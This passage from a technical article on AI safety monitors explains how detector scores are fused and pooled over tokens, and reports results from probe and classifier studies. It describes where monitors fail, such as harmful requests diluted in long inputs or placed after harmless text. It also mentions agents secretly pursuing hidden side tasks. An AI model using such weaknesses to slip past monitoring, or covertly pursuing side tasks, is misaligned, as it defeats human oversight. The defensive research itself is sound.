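| Method | Detection rate |
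|---|---|
| One detector | 37% |
| OR of two alarms | 49% |
| AND of two alarms | 58% |
| Sum of log-odds | 69% |

This calculation assumes both detectors are equally good. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics Combining Score level and Decision level Fusion* warns that combining decisions with AND or OR can worsen performance when the detectors differ greatly in quality. It also describes a method that avoids this by choosing the thresholds together for a fixed false acceptance rate.

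OR is close to ideal when the detectors cover different forms of harm. Suppose every harmful conversation triggers exactly one of two detectors, each equally often, while the other detector scores it like a harmless conversation. The joint likelihood ratio is the mean of the two detectors' ratios. For ratios of 100 and 1, the mean is 50.5. The mean is always at least half the larger ratio, so one strong detection is nearly enough for an alarm.

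AND comes close to averaging when every harmful conversation triggers both detectors and every harmless one triggers exactly one by mistake. The joint ratio is then the harmonic mean of the two detectors' ratios. This is at most twice the smaller ratio, so one low ratio keeps the joint ratio low however high the other is.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

A builder can average the scores themselves, which forecasters call linear pooling, or average their log-odds and convert the result back into a probability. The two methods can rank conversations differently:

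| Scores | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.40 | 0.695 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.7, the average of probabilities misses the conversation with scores of 0.99 and 0.40, while the average of log-odds ranks it highest. The log-odds scale stretches the scores near 0 and 1, so that the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is as long as the step from 0.5 to 0.91. A very confident detector can therefore outweigh a doubtful one.

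This is an advantage only if the detector's confidence is justified. If an overconfident detector gives 0.9999 instead of 0.99, averaging log-odds raises the combined score from 0.89 to 0.99, while averaging probabilities raises it by only 0.005. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and determines the result alone, much as a 0 does in a product. Builders can prevent this by capping extreme scores.

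Alexandre and colleagues' proof implies that the choice makes no difference with two detectors and a threshold of 0.5. It matters more for monitors with strict thresholds or more than two detectors.

### Why averages are underconfident

Averaging probabilities damages calibration even when every detector is perfectly calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the middle.

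Suppose half of 1,000 conversations are harmful. Two detectors with independent errors each give 0.9 to 90% of the harmful conversations and 10% of the harmless ones, and 0.1 to the rest. Each detector is calibrated, but their average is not:

| Scores | Conversations | Harmful | Average score | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.9 | 410 | 405 | 0.9 | 98.8% |
| One 0.9 and one 0.1 | 180 | 90 | 0.5 | 50% |
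| Both 0.1 | 410 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.2% |

The theorem does not depend on independence. Let p and q be two calibrated scores, let Z be their average, and let Y be 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one. Calibration makes the mean of Yp equal to the mean of p², and the mean of Yq equal to the mean of q². The mean of YZ is therefore the mean of (p² + q²)/2. If Z were calibrated, the mean of YZ would also equal the mean of Z². But

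(p² + q²)/2 − Z² = (p − q)²/4,

so the two can be equal only if p and q are always the same. Otherwise the mean of YZ is too large, which means that harm rises more steeply than the average score does. Overall, high averages are too low and low averages too high.

Averaging log-odds doesn't solve the problem. Two scores of 0.9 still give 0.9, although the true share in the example is 98.8%.

### Pushing the average outward

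One remedy is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which moves the resulting probability towards 0 or 1. In the example, a factor of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.988, the true share.

The reason for doing this is that detectors may have different information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two political analysts, one in Russia and one in the United States, who each follow the local news. If both arrive at a probability of 0.9 from different evidence, their combined evidence is stronger than either analyst's alone. The same applies to two detectors that read different signals.

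If the detectors use the same information, however, the second score adds nothing and the right factor is 1. Overconfident detectors also need a smaller factor. If the detectors in the example gave 0.98 and 0.02 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, each would be overconfident, but their average of 0.98 would be almost right when both scores are high. Doubling the log-odds of that average would give 0.9996, which implies 4 harmless conversations in 10,000 when the true number is about 120.

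Rare harms create a more serious problem, because multiplying plain log-odds by a factor pushes scores away from 0.5. With a base rate of 1%, two independent scores of 0.1 are both evidence of harm and should combine to 0.55, but doubling their average log-odds gives 0.012, which is lower than either score. The factor has to push scores away from the base rate instead, as it does in the formula with the L(b) term.

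A builder can fit a factor to labelled cases instead of guessing it. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the weighted average through a curve with two parameters, α and β. Setting both to 1 leaves the average unchanged, while setting both to 2 raises an average of 0.9 to 0.972. Unequal values bend the curve more on one side, which suits rare harms. According to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), forecasters use this method less than the plain average.

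Like Platt scaling, the curve cannot change the ranking of conversations, so it matters mainly when the pooled score is one input to a larger rule, such as an AND that multiplies its inputs.

### Why correlated errors limit any average

Averaging improves detection because separate errors partly cancel. Errors that the detectors share do not. If each detector's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n detectors is

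σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As n grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving σ²ρ. The table extends the earlier calculation with normally distributed log-odds, again at a 1% false positive rate.

| Number of detectors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% | 41% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 69% | 46% |

When detectors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of them does no better than averaging two independent ones. Adding one detector that makes different mistakes therefore helps more than adding many similar ones. In the extreme case, detector A raises an alarm only when detector B does, as when both are the same probe with different thresholds. Barreno and colleagues prove that combining such nested detectors gains nothing, provided that the likelihood ratio rises with the number of alarms.

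Correlation also affects the best weights. If two detectors are equally good and have equally large errors, equal weights are best at any correlation. If one is much worse, its best weight can be negative. Suppose detector A separates harmful from harmless conversations by two standard deviations, detector B separates them by only one, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best combination then subtracts half of B's log-odds from A's, because B is more useful for cancelling the shared error than for detecting harm. A negative weight is risky because it lowers the alarm score when B detects something. It also depends on a correlation that may change with the traffic.

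How much averaging helps depends on how correlated the detectors' scores are within harmful conversations and within harmless ones. Two good detectors will also have correlated scores across harmful and harmless conversations together, because both respond to harm, but this doesn't limit the benefit of averaging them.

### Averaging a probe with a text classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* provides some of the best evidence that averaging log-odds works in a safety monitor. The paper concerns requests for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One detector is a linear probe that reads the protected model's activations at every layer. The other two are separate language models that read the text of the exchange. Anthropic fine-tuned the small one from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one is about a third of its size.

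For each pair of detectors, the researchers calculated

α z₁ + (1 − α) z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the two log-odds and α is the weight. They tested the pairs on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to get past the safeguards, with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. Combining the probe with the small classifier let the fewest attacks through, far fewer than either detector did alone. Combining the small and extra-small classifiers helped only modestly.

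The likely reason is that the scores of the probe and the small classifier had a lower rank correlation than those of the two text classifiers, even though all three detectors learned from similar data. The researchers measured this correlation across all the attack attempts, so part of it may reflect differences in harmfulness between attempts rather than shared errors.

The paper tunes α for each pair on the same test set it uses to report results, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new data. This probably matters little for the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights were nearly optimal. More importantly, the paper reports no results for the minimum, maximum or product of the same scores, so it shows that averaging these detectors beats using one of them, but not that averaging beats the other operators.

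Averaging over neighbouring tokens also helped. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's log-odds over 16 tokens at a time so that a single stray token could not make a harmless text look harmful. The probe missed more attacks when they removed either this averaging or a training loss that emphasises the highest-scoring tokens, and it did worst when they removed both. Windows much longer than 16 tokens also reduced performance.

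In the production system, the final log-odds for the exchanges that the probe passes on to the text classifier are

0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

If the probe gives 0.9 and the classifier 0.3, for example, the final score is 0.70. The system combines this average with an AND, because the classifier runs only when an exchange exceeds the probe's own threshold. The classifier therefore cannot make up for exchanges the probe misses.

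Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The table compares the system with three earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

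| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then average of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

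The table shows a clear saving in compute, but the improvement in robustness is uncertain. The last rate comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, and the rate above it comes from five in 569,000. If the production system were as vulnerable as the one before it, testers would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed some of the forbidden questions during testing. The test on the fixed set of 7,000 exchanges is therefore better evidence for averaging than this table.

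### Averaging across layers

Probes on different layers of one model can also form an ensemble, a group of detectors with a combined score. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, then use them to catch AI agents that secretly work on a side task. After each agent step, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer, once as "No" and once as "Yes". A probe's result is its score for "No" minus its score for "Yes".

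Two of the four designs train a separate probe on each of six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and average the probes' probabilities rather than their log-odds. These designs exclude any layer whose probe has barely learned anything, but all six layers passed this check. The other two designs take the six layers together as input.

The table gives results on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks for AI agents with hidden side tasks, for the largest model of two families.

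| Probe design | Kimi K3: detection at 1% false positives | Nemotron-3 Ultra: detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six linear probes | 16% | 46% |
| Average of six small neural networks | 31% | 39% |
| Layers together, with attention | 61% | 30% |
| Layers together, with averages and covariances | 65% | 29% |

Joint probes, which read the layers together, did much better than averaged probes for Kimi K3 but worse for Nemotron-3 Ultra. The gap for Kimi K3 was smaller when measured by area under the ROC curve, which was 0.89 and 0.94 for the averages and 0.98 for both joint designs. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the same steps they tested, so the rates could differ on new data. The joint probes also read many tokens while the averaged probes read only one, so the joint probes' advantage for Kimi K3 may not come from reading the layers together. The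 comparison doesn't measure how much the averages gained over a single layer.

There is reason to expect joint training to help, because it sets the weights for all layers at once and can therefore give less weight to layers that repeat one another. An equal average of separately trained probes can't adjust for this correlation. Anthropic's linear probe, which also reads all layers together, is trained jointly. Its log-odds are a sum with one contribution from each layer, and it missed more attacks when it had fewer layers.

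### Averaging detectors with different training data

Training each detector on different data is another way to reduce shared errors. Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, fine-tuned nine copies of a small classifier, each on a different dataset of malicious prompts. For every new prompt, their system picks some of the nine at random. It shifts each classifier's score so that its best threshold becomes 0.5, averages the shifted scores and raises an alarm if the average is above 0.5. This is the same as checking whether the average original score is above the average threshold. The shift aligns the thresholds but does not put the scores on a common scale, and a shifted score can exceed 1.

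The performance measure was the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. In a variant, a small additional model predicts which classifier best suits the prompt and selects it.

| Classifiers used | All chosen at random | One chosen by prediction, the rest at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.740 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.757 | 0.769 |
| 9 | 0.764 | 0.764 |

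Most of the gain from random selection came with the first five classifiers, as expected from the formula for correlated errors. But error rates were still high. With five random classifiers, the system missed 34% of malicious prompts and flagged 31% of harmless ones. The test set contained so many malicious prompts that flagging every prompt would have scored 0.886.

Hassan and colleagues added a tenth classifier, trained on a type of attack that was new to the system. When the additional model chose only one classifier for each prompt, the F1 score on the new attacks rose from 0.70 to 0.92. The gain shrank as more classifiers were averaged, because the scores of those without the relevant training diluted the useful one. When each detector covers a different form of harm, the likelihood ratio supports using something close to an OR, or a way to choose the right detector.

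## Combining scores over the tokens of a conversation

Before a rule can use the "makes a threat" detector, the monitor has to merge that detector's token scores into one. Engineers call this step pooling too, although it merges scores from one detector rather than several. A conversation contains a threat if any of its tokens is part of one, so detecting a threat means computing an OR over all the tokens, which can have a million inputs. Even a monitor with a single detector and no rule has to choose an operator for this OR.

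### Ways to pool token scores

The simplest choices are the mean and the maximum of all token scores. Others are:

- **Last token:** the score at the end of the text. It can reflect earlier passages, because each token's activations depend on the tokens before it.
- **Exponential moving average:** a running value that moves part of the way towards each new score. At each token, the new value is α times the current score plus 1 − α times the old value. The monitor then takes the highest value reached.
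- **Maximum of rolling means:** the highest average in any window of, say, ten consecutive tokens.
- **Attention-weighted pooling:** a weighted average in which the probe learns which tokens matter. For each token it computes a value v and a relevance r, and weights the value by e^r.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried softmax pooling, which uses each token's own score, divided by a constant (the temperature), as its relevance. The result is close to the maximum score at low temperatures and close to the mean at high ones.

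In the invented example below, a few of a text's 10,000 tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01. For attention-weighted pooling, the high-scoring tokens have a relevance 5 points above the rest.

| Pooling | One token at 0.9 | Ten consecutive tokens at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.90 |
| Maximum of rolling means, ten-token window | 0.10 | 0.90 |
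| Attention-weighted | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Ten harmful tokens barely change the mean score of a 10,000-token text. A threshold of 0.0105 would catch them in theory, but the averages of harmless texts probably vary by much more than 0.001. Attention weighting reduces this dilution but doesn't remove it. Each harmful token has 148 times the weight of a harmless one, but the 9,990 harmless tokens still have more weight in total. In a text of only 100 tokens, the same ten would produce an attention-weighted score of 0.85, so an attention probe that works on short texts can fail on long ones.

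Dilution also weakens training. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, study detectors of false statements in a model's answers. They compare the gradients under maximum and mean pooling, which determine how much each training example changes the detector. If only s of an answer's T tokens carry any signal, the gradient is larger under maximum pooling by a factor that grows at least in proportion to T/s. The proof assumes that the other tokens contribute exactly nothing.

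### How false alarms grow with length

The maximum finds a harmful passage in a text of any length, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a probability p of exceeding the threshold, and the errors are independent, a harmless text of n tokens raises an alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, 63% of 1,000-token texts would trigger a false alarm. To reduce this to 1%, the builder would need a p of about one in 100,000, or about one in 100 million for texts of a million tokens.

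The false-alarm rate per token is a poor guide to the rate per conversation, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and their errors are rarely independent. Gao notes that without any assumption about dependence, the rate per conversation can be anywhere from p to np (or 1, if np is larger). These Fréchet bounds for OR run from 0.1% to 100% in the example. If errors always come in runs of 20 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens has only 50 separate chances of a false alarm, and the rate falls from 63% to 5%. If the probe misjudges either a whole text or none of it, the rate is 0.1%.

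A rolling mean filters out isolated errors, but it does not reduce an error that lasts as long as the window. This matters for a probe that reacts to a topic rather than a word, because a topic can span many tokens.

### Google's test on inputs of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues measured both failures on very long inputs. They trained their probes for cyberattack requests on 3,175 texts, none from the long-input sets, because adding long inputs made training 22 times as expensive. For the test, they placed harmless coding requests before or after whole code repositories, producing inputs that averaged over 900,000 tokens. They built long attacks similarly, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

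They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points (seeds) and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They chose the thresholds on the same data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The validation data contained no long inputs either.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
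| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention-trained probe, read with a maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe, read with a maximum | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% |

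The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score. This keeps 900,000 harmless tokens from diluting the effect of a short harmful request, and it gives a single odd token less influence than taking the maximum over individual tokens would.

The attention probe missed most long attacks, as the dilution example suggests. Taking the maximum of its token values instead of their weighted average caught them all but flagged almost half of the harmless inputs. Training did not penalize the probe for high values on tokens with low weights, and the maximum ignores those weights. The attention probe also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so length was not the only problem.

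These results depend on thresholds chosen for short texts. The upward bias of the maximum grows with length, from 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 tokens to about 4.9 for a million if the noise is independent and normally distributed. A threshold set on long inputs would have reduced the 43.97% but missed some attacks. The table therefore shows which designs carry over from short texts to long ones, not which pooling method ranks long texts best. The selected probe still outperformed the mean at a different threshold. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, the probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of harmless inputs, while the mean missed every attack.

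Small differences in the table mean little, because it has no error bars and the paper gives conflicting sizes for the set of long attacks. If the set contained 231 attacks, as most of the percentages suggest, the selected probe missed seven and the exponential moving average missed four. Kramár and colleagues did test how much the choice of seed affects the overall error across all nine test sets. The selected probe beat the mean, moving-average, attention and maximum baselines in over 99% of resamplings, but was indistinguishable from two other new designs. Results varied widely between seeds for several designs that use a maximum, so a builder who trains only one probe could get much worse results than the table suggests.

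The long attacks also suit local pooling because each contains a single compact request. In another test set, where the harmful intent emerges over several messages, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks.

### Short texts and scattered evidence

McKenzie and colleagues found a different ranking on much shorter texts. Attention, softmax and mean pooling were the best at recognising high-stakes conversations, and using only the last token consistently worked poorly. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole context, which only those three methods take into account. The maximum score and the highest 40-token rolling mean did nearly as well on a set of medical dialogues, where specific words may have been decisive.

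Their attention probe made both types of error on hand-written prompts. A prompt that asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people got a lower score because of its harmless first half. A question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" set off a false alarm, which disappeared when they removed the word "emergency".

Attention also needs enough harmful examples to learn which tokens matter. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling did worse than a plain mean on two datasets of harmful and harmless replies. Having few harmful examples may partly explain this, but attention still did worse with balanced classes.

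A probe can also fail because the monitor pools its scores differently in use than in training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes on the last token, then compared using the score at that token with other methods, such as taking the maximum score over all tokens. Using the last token's score was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. This does not contradict McKenzie and colleagues, who trained a separate probe for each kind of pooling.

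In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) attribute many false alarms in long technical conversations to pooling that lets a few keywords dominate. A harmless discussion among biologists contains many of the same terms as a request for help with a biological weapon. Their method averages the log-odds in windows of 16 tokens, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* does, and then trains on the average of the eight highest windows. This second step is an ordered weighted average that gives the top eight positions equal weight and the rest none. They also penalise uneven window scores, but only in harmless texts, because a harmful conversation can have evidence in several separate places.

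The table shows how probes on three language models performed on conversations about chemical weapons. The measure is the area under the ROC curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to strict thresholds.

| Pooling in training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-mean attention | 70.1% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| Softmax over windows | 78.9% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
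| Average of top eight windows | 81.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| Top eight, with penalty in harmless texts | 81.7% | 76.2% | 78.1% |

The type of probe that Google selected did worst here, although it succeeded on million-token inputs, so it is not the best choice everywhere. On Llama 3.1, the top eight windows scored about two points higher than softmax, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.8 points for the top-eight result.

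Requiring eight windows also doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence. The windows move one token at a time, so a single extreme token appears in 16 of them and can account for all of the top eight. Averaging within each window suppresses such a token more than averaging across windows does. A builder who wants separate pieces of evidence would have to choose windows that don't overlap.

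The advantage over softmax shrank to about one point or less on the high-stakes texts from McKenzie et al. He et al. point out that these texts average about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons conversations, and that "high-stakes" is a looser category. They also report that their probe still does worse on long expert discussions full of technical terms, where suspicious scores are sustained rather than isolated.

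### Setting the threshold on whole conversations

Counting false alarms per conversation can account for a conversation's length and the correlation between its scores without modelling either. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed threshold and raises an alarm at the first step that crosses it, where a step can be a token, a stage of reasoning or a reply. This is an OR over steps, and the main task is choosing the threshold.

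Suppose the builder has n harmless conversations and wants a false-alarm rate of at most ε. For any threshold, let k be the number of these conversations in which at least one step raises an alarm. The method picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 99 conversations and a limit of 5%, the method allows four false alarms. The added 1 corrects for the chance that the sample had unusually few false alarms. The limit then holds on average over possible samples, if new conversations resemble those in the sample.

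Gao calculates that a builder who wants 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, even if none of them raises an alarm. The thousands of tokens in each conversation do not count as separate cases.

Neither guarantee holds if conversations become longer than those used for calibration. A threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of 1,000-token conversations would give them on 40% of conversations ten times as long, assuming their ten parts are independent. Gao gives the same figure for an AI agent that makes ten attempts at one task. The builder can calibrate a separate threshold for each range of lengths, or lower the false-alarm limit enough to keep the rate acceptable on the longest conversations.

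Schirmer and colleagues compared their single threshold with *E-valuator* (2025), a method that learns how scores are distributed at each step and accumulates evidence over the sequence. On mathematical reasoning, the two detected similar shares of wrong solutions, but the single threshold raised alarms earlier. They differed more on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, the single threshold caught about 32% of harmful conversations and *E-valuator* caught 54%, according to the article *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*. The single threshold raised alarms after about 26% of the conversation on average, compared with 55% for *E-valuator*. On another dataset, where the score came from a classifier trained for the task, both caught nearly everything. Accumulating evidence probably helps most when no single step gives a strong signal.

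### Suspicion that builds up over several turns

A maximum and an average don't reflect how long a score persists, because both are idempotent (combining equal scores returns the same score). Twenty turns at 0.5 therefore get a combined score of 0.5, the same as a single turn, and don't pass a threshold of 0.7. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) makes this point about averages.

*SafeDream* (2026) adds up evidence across turns instead. At each turn, it takes the log-odds of the risk score, subtracts the average log-odds for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below 0. If that average corresponds to a risk score of 0.1, a turn scoring 0.5 adds 2.2, so five such turns bring the total to 11. With a threshold of 10, the monitor raises an alarm on the fifth turn, although no single turn would have triggered it.

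As when summing over several detectors, summing over turns counts shared evidence more than once. The total can also drift upward in long harmless conversations, because random fluctuations can raise it but the floor at 0 limits how far they can lower it. Subtracting slightly more than the harmless average from each score prevents this drift, but makes the monitor slower to detect weak signals.

### Pooling before or after AND

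When a rule joins two concepts with AND, the monitor can pool each concept's scores over the conversation and then apply AND, or apply AND at every token and then pool the results. If it pools by taking the maximum, pooling first never gives a lower result. At any token, neither concept's score can exceed that concept's maximum over the conversation. If the AND operator is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output, the AND of the two scores therefore cannot exceed the AND of the two maxima. This is true at every token, including the one where the AND is highest, and it applies to both t-norms and means.

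The two orders can give completely different results. Suppose a user asks for help with a thriller in which a kidnapper writes a threatening letter, and 3,000 tokens later asks for an email that collects card details for a club dinner. The threat score peaks in the first part and the payment score in the second, both at 0.9. Each score is 0.1 where the other peaks, and both are low everywhere else.

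| AND operator | Maximum first, then AND | AND at each token, then maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.80 | 0 |

Pooling first raises a false alarm here if the rule is meant to catch threats that demand payment. But pooling first suits a rule such as "expresses anger at a named person AND asks for that person's address", because the request is just as worrying an hour after the outburst. Applying AND at each token suits concepts that describe the same words, such as "writes content" and "tells the reader to click".

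Many rules need concepts to appear close together, but not on the same token. In "Pay by Friday or I'll publish the photos", the demand and the threat are in the same sentence but on different words, so an AND at each token could miss them. A monitor can instead take each concept's maximum score within a window, apply AND to those maximums, and then take the highest result across all windows. This is the same as applying AND before pooling if the window is one token long, and the same as pooling before applying AND if the window covers the whole conversation. GAVEL also evaluates its rules over a window.

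The window length strongly affects false alarms. Suppose two detectors each have a 0.001 chance of a false alarm per token, all errors are independent, and the monitor divides a harmless 1,000-token text into non-overlapping windows.

| Window | Harmless texts in which both detectors raise an alarm in the same window |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.1% |
| 50 tokens | 5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 40% |

AND gives little protection against false alarms if each concept can reach a high score by mistake anywhere in a long conversation. Requiring the high scores to occur within the same short window of tokens reduces these false alarms. The best window is the shortest one that still covers the distance between the concepts in real cases of the harm.

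With mean pooling, a monitor can average each concept's scores over the tokens and then apply AND, or apply AND at each token and then average the results. The effect of this order depends on the operator. Suppose each of two concepts scores 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. If they score 1 on opposite halves, the minimum gives 0.5 when the monitor averages first and 0 when it applies AND first. If they score 1 on the same half, the Łukasiewicz AND gives 0 when the monitor averages first and 0.5 when it applies AND first. For the product, the AND-first result minus the average-first result equals the covariance of the two concepts' scores across tokens.

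The order of negating and taking the maximum also matters. "NOT addresses a child" normally means that no part of the conversation addresses a child, so the monitor should take the maximum over tokens first and then negate it. If the child detector peaks at 0.9, this gives 0.1. If the monitor instead negates every token's score and then takes the maximum, one token with a child score of 0.05 is enough to give 0.95. Almost every conversation contains such a token, so the condition would nearly always hold and the exception would have almost no effect.

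## Training detectors through the rule

A builder who trains each detector separately, as Rozenfeld and colleagues did for GAVEL, needs labelled examples of every concept. Sometimes only the outcome has labels. For example, reviewers may have marked which conversations were phishing but not which of them contained an instruction to click. The detectors can still learn, because a training program can trace the error in the rule's result back through the operator to each detector's score. The operator determines which detectors learn from a conversation, and how much.

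### From the label to the detectors

Training repeats the same steps for each conversation. The detectors score it, the operator combines the scores, and the program compares the result with the label, which is 1 if the conversation satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The program then computes the gradient, a list of slopes that show how much the result changes per unit change in each score. It uses these slopes to adjust each detector so that its score moves to reduce the error. A larger slope means a larger adjustment, and a slope of 0 leaves the detector unchanged for that conversation.

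This method can correct a detector's scores on unlabelled inputs. An example in van Krieken's *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) is the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Suppose a network gives an image 0.6 for red and 0.9 for green. If AND is computed as a product, the rule's score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. The slope of this score is −0.9 with respect to red and −0.6 with respect to green, so training lowers red more than green. This is an improvement if the light is green, but the rule alone can't establish that it is.

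### What each AND operator passes back

The slopes that determine how much a detector's error changes the result also determine which detectors learn. With the minimum, only the lowest-scoring detector learns. With the product, each detector learns in proportion to the other detectors' scores multiplied together. With the Łukasiewicz AND of n scores, all the detectors learn equally if the scores add up to more than n − 1. Otherwise, the result is 0 and no detector learns.

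Suppose a conversation satisfies an AND of three concepts, but the detectors give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3:

| Operator | Result | Slope for 0.9 | Slope for 0.6 | Slope for 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Logarithm of the product | −1.82 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three scores add up to 1.8, but the Łukasiewicz AND is 0 unless they add up to more than 2. The error is as large as it can be, yet training doesn't change the detectors. The phishing rule avoids this problem with the same scores because its OR first adds 0.6 and 0.3, which keeps the AND above 0.

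The product has a milder form of the same weakness. If two detectors both give 0.1 to a conversation that contains both concepts, the product's slope with respect to each score is only 0.1, although both scores need to rise a long way. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) criticizes the product for this reason and recommends using its logarithm where possible. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the slope for a score a is 1/a, which does not depend on the other scores and is largest for the lowest score.

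Many classifiers get this benefit automatically because they train with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. When a conversation satisfies the rule, the log loss of a product AND is −ln(abc), and its slope for a is −1/a, which doesn't depend on the other scores. When the conversation doesn't satisfy the rule, the loss is −ln(1 − abc), and the slope for a is bc/(1 − abc), which does depend on them. The benefit also disappears if the AND is inside a larger rule, because the logarithm applies only to the final result.

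Long rules are the hardest to start training. If new detectors give about 0.5 to everything, the slopes of the product halve with each added concept. Łukasiewicz has a gradient only when the shortfalls, 1 − a for each score a, add up to less than 1. Three scores of 0.5 have shortfalls totalling 1.5, so rules with three or more concepts start with no gradient at all. Van Krieken and colleagues use this condition to prove that Łukasiewicz has a gradient for only 1/n! of all possible combinations of n scores, which is half of them for two scores and a sixth for three.

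| Concepts in the AND | Product: slope when every score is 0.5 | Łukasiewicz: share of score combinations with a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.00003% |

The OR operators follow the same patterns in reverse. The maximum trains only the highest-scoring detector. With the product form, a detector learns little if another already scores high. The Łukasiewicz OR trains every detector equally until the scores add up to 1, and then trains none.

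The minimum and maximum keep a strong gradient in rules of any length, but the gradient's direction can change abruptly. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of (A OR B) AND (NOT A OR C), where A, B and C start with scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Training raises A until it passes 0.5. The second clause then scores lower than the first, so training pushes A back down, and A hovers around 0.5 without satisfying the rule. From random starting scores, training satisfied this rule in 88.8% of attempts.

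### Direct comparisons

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) compared the operators on MNIST Addition. Each training example is a pair of handwritten digit images labelled only with their sum, and the network has to work out the digits. For instance, a sum of 2 means (0 AND 2) OR (1 AND 1) OR (2 AND 0). The network recognised 91.7% of digits with the product operators, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz, and 82.9% with minimum and maximum.

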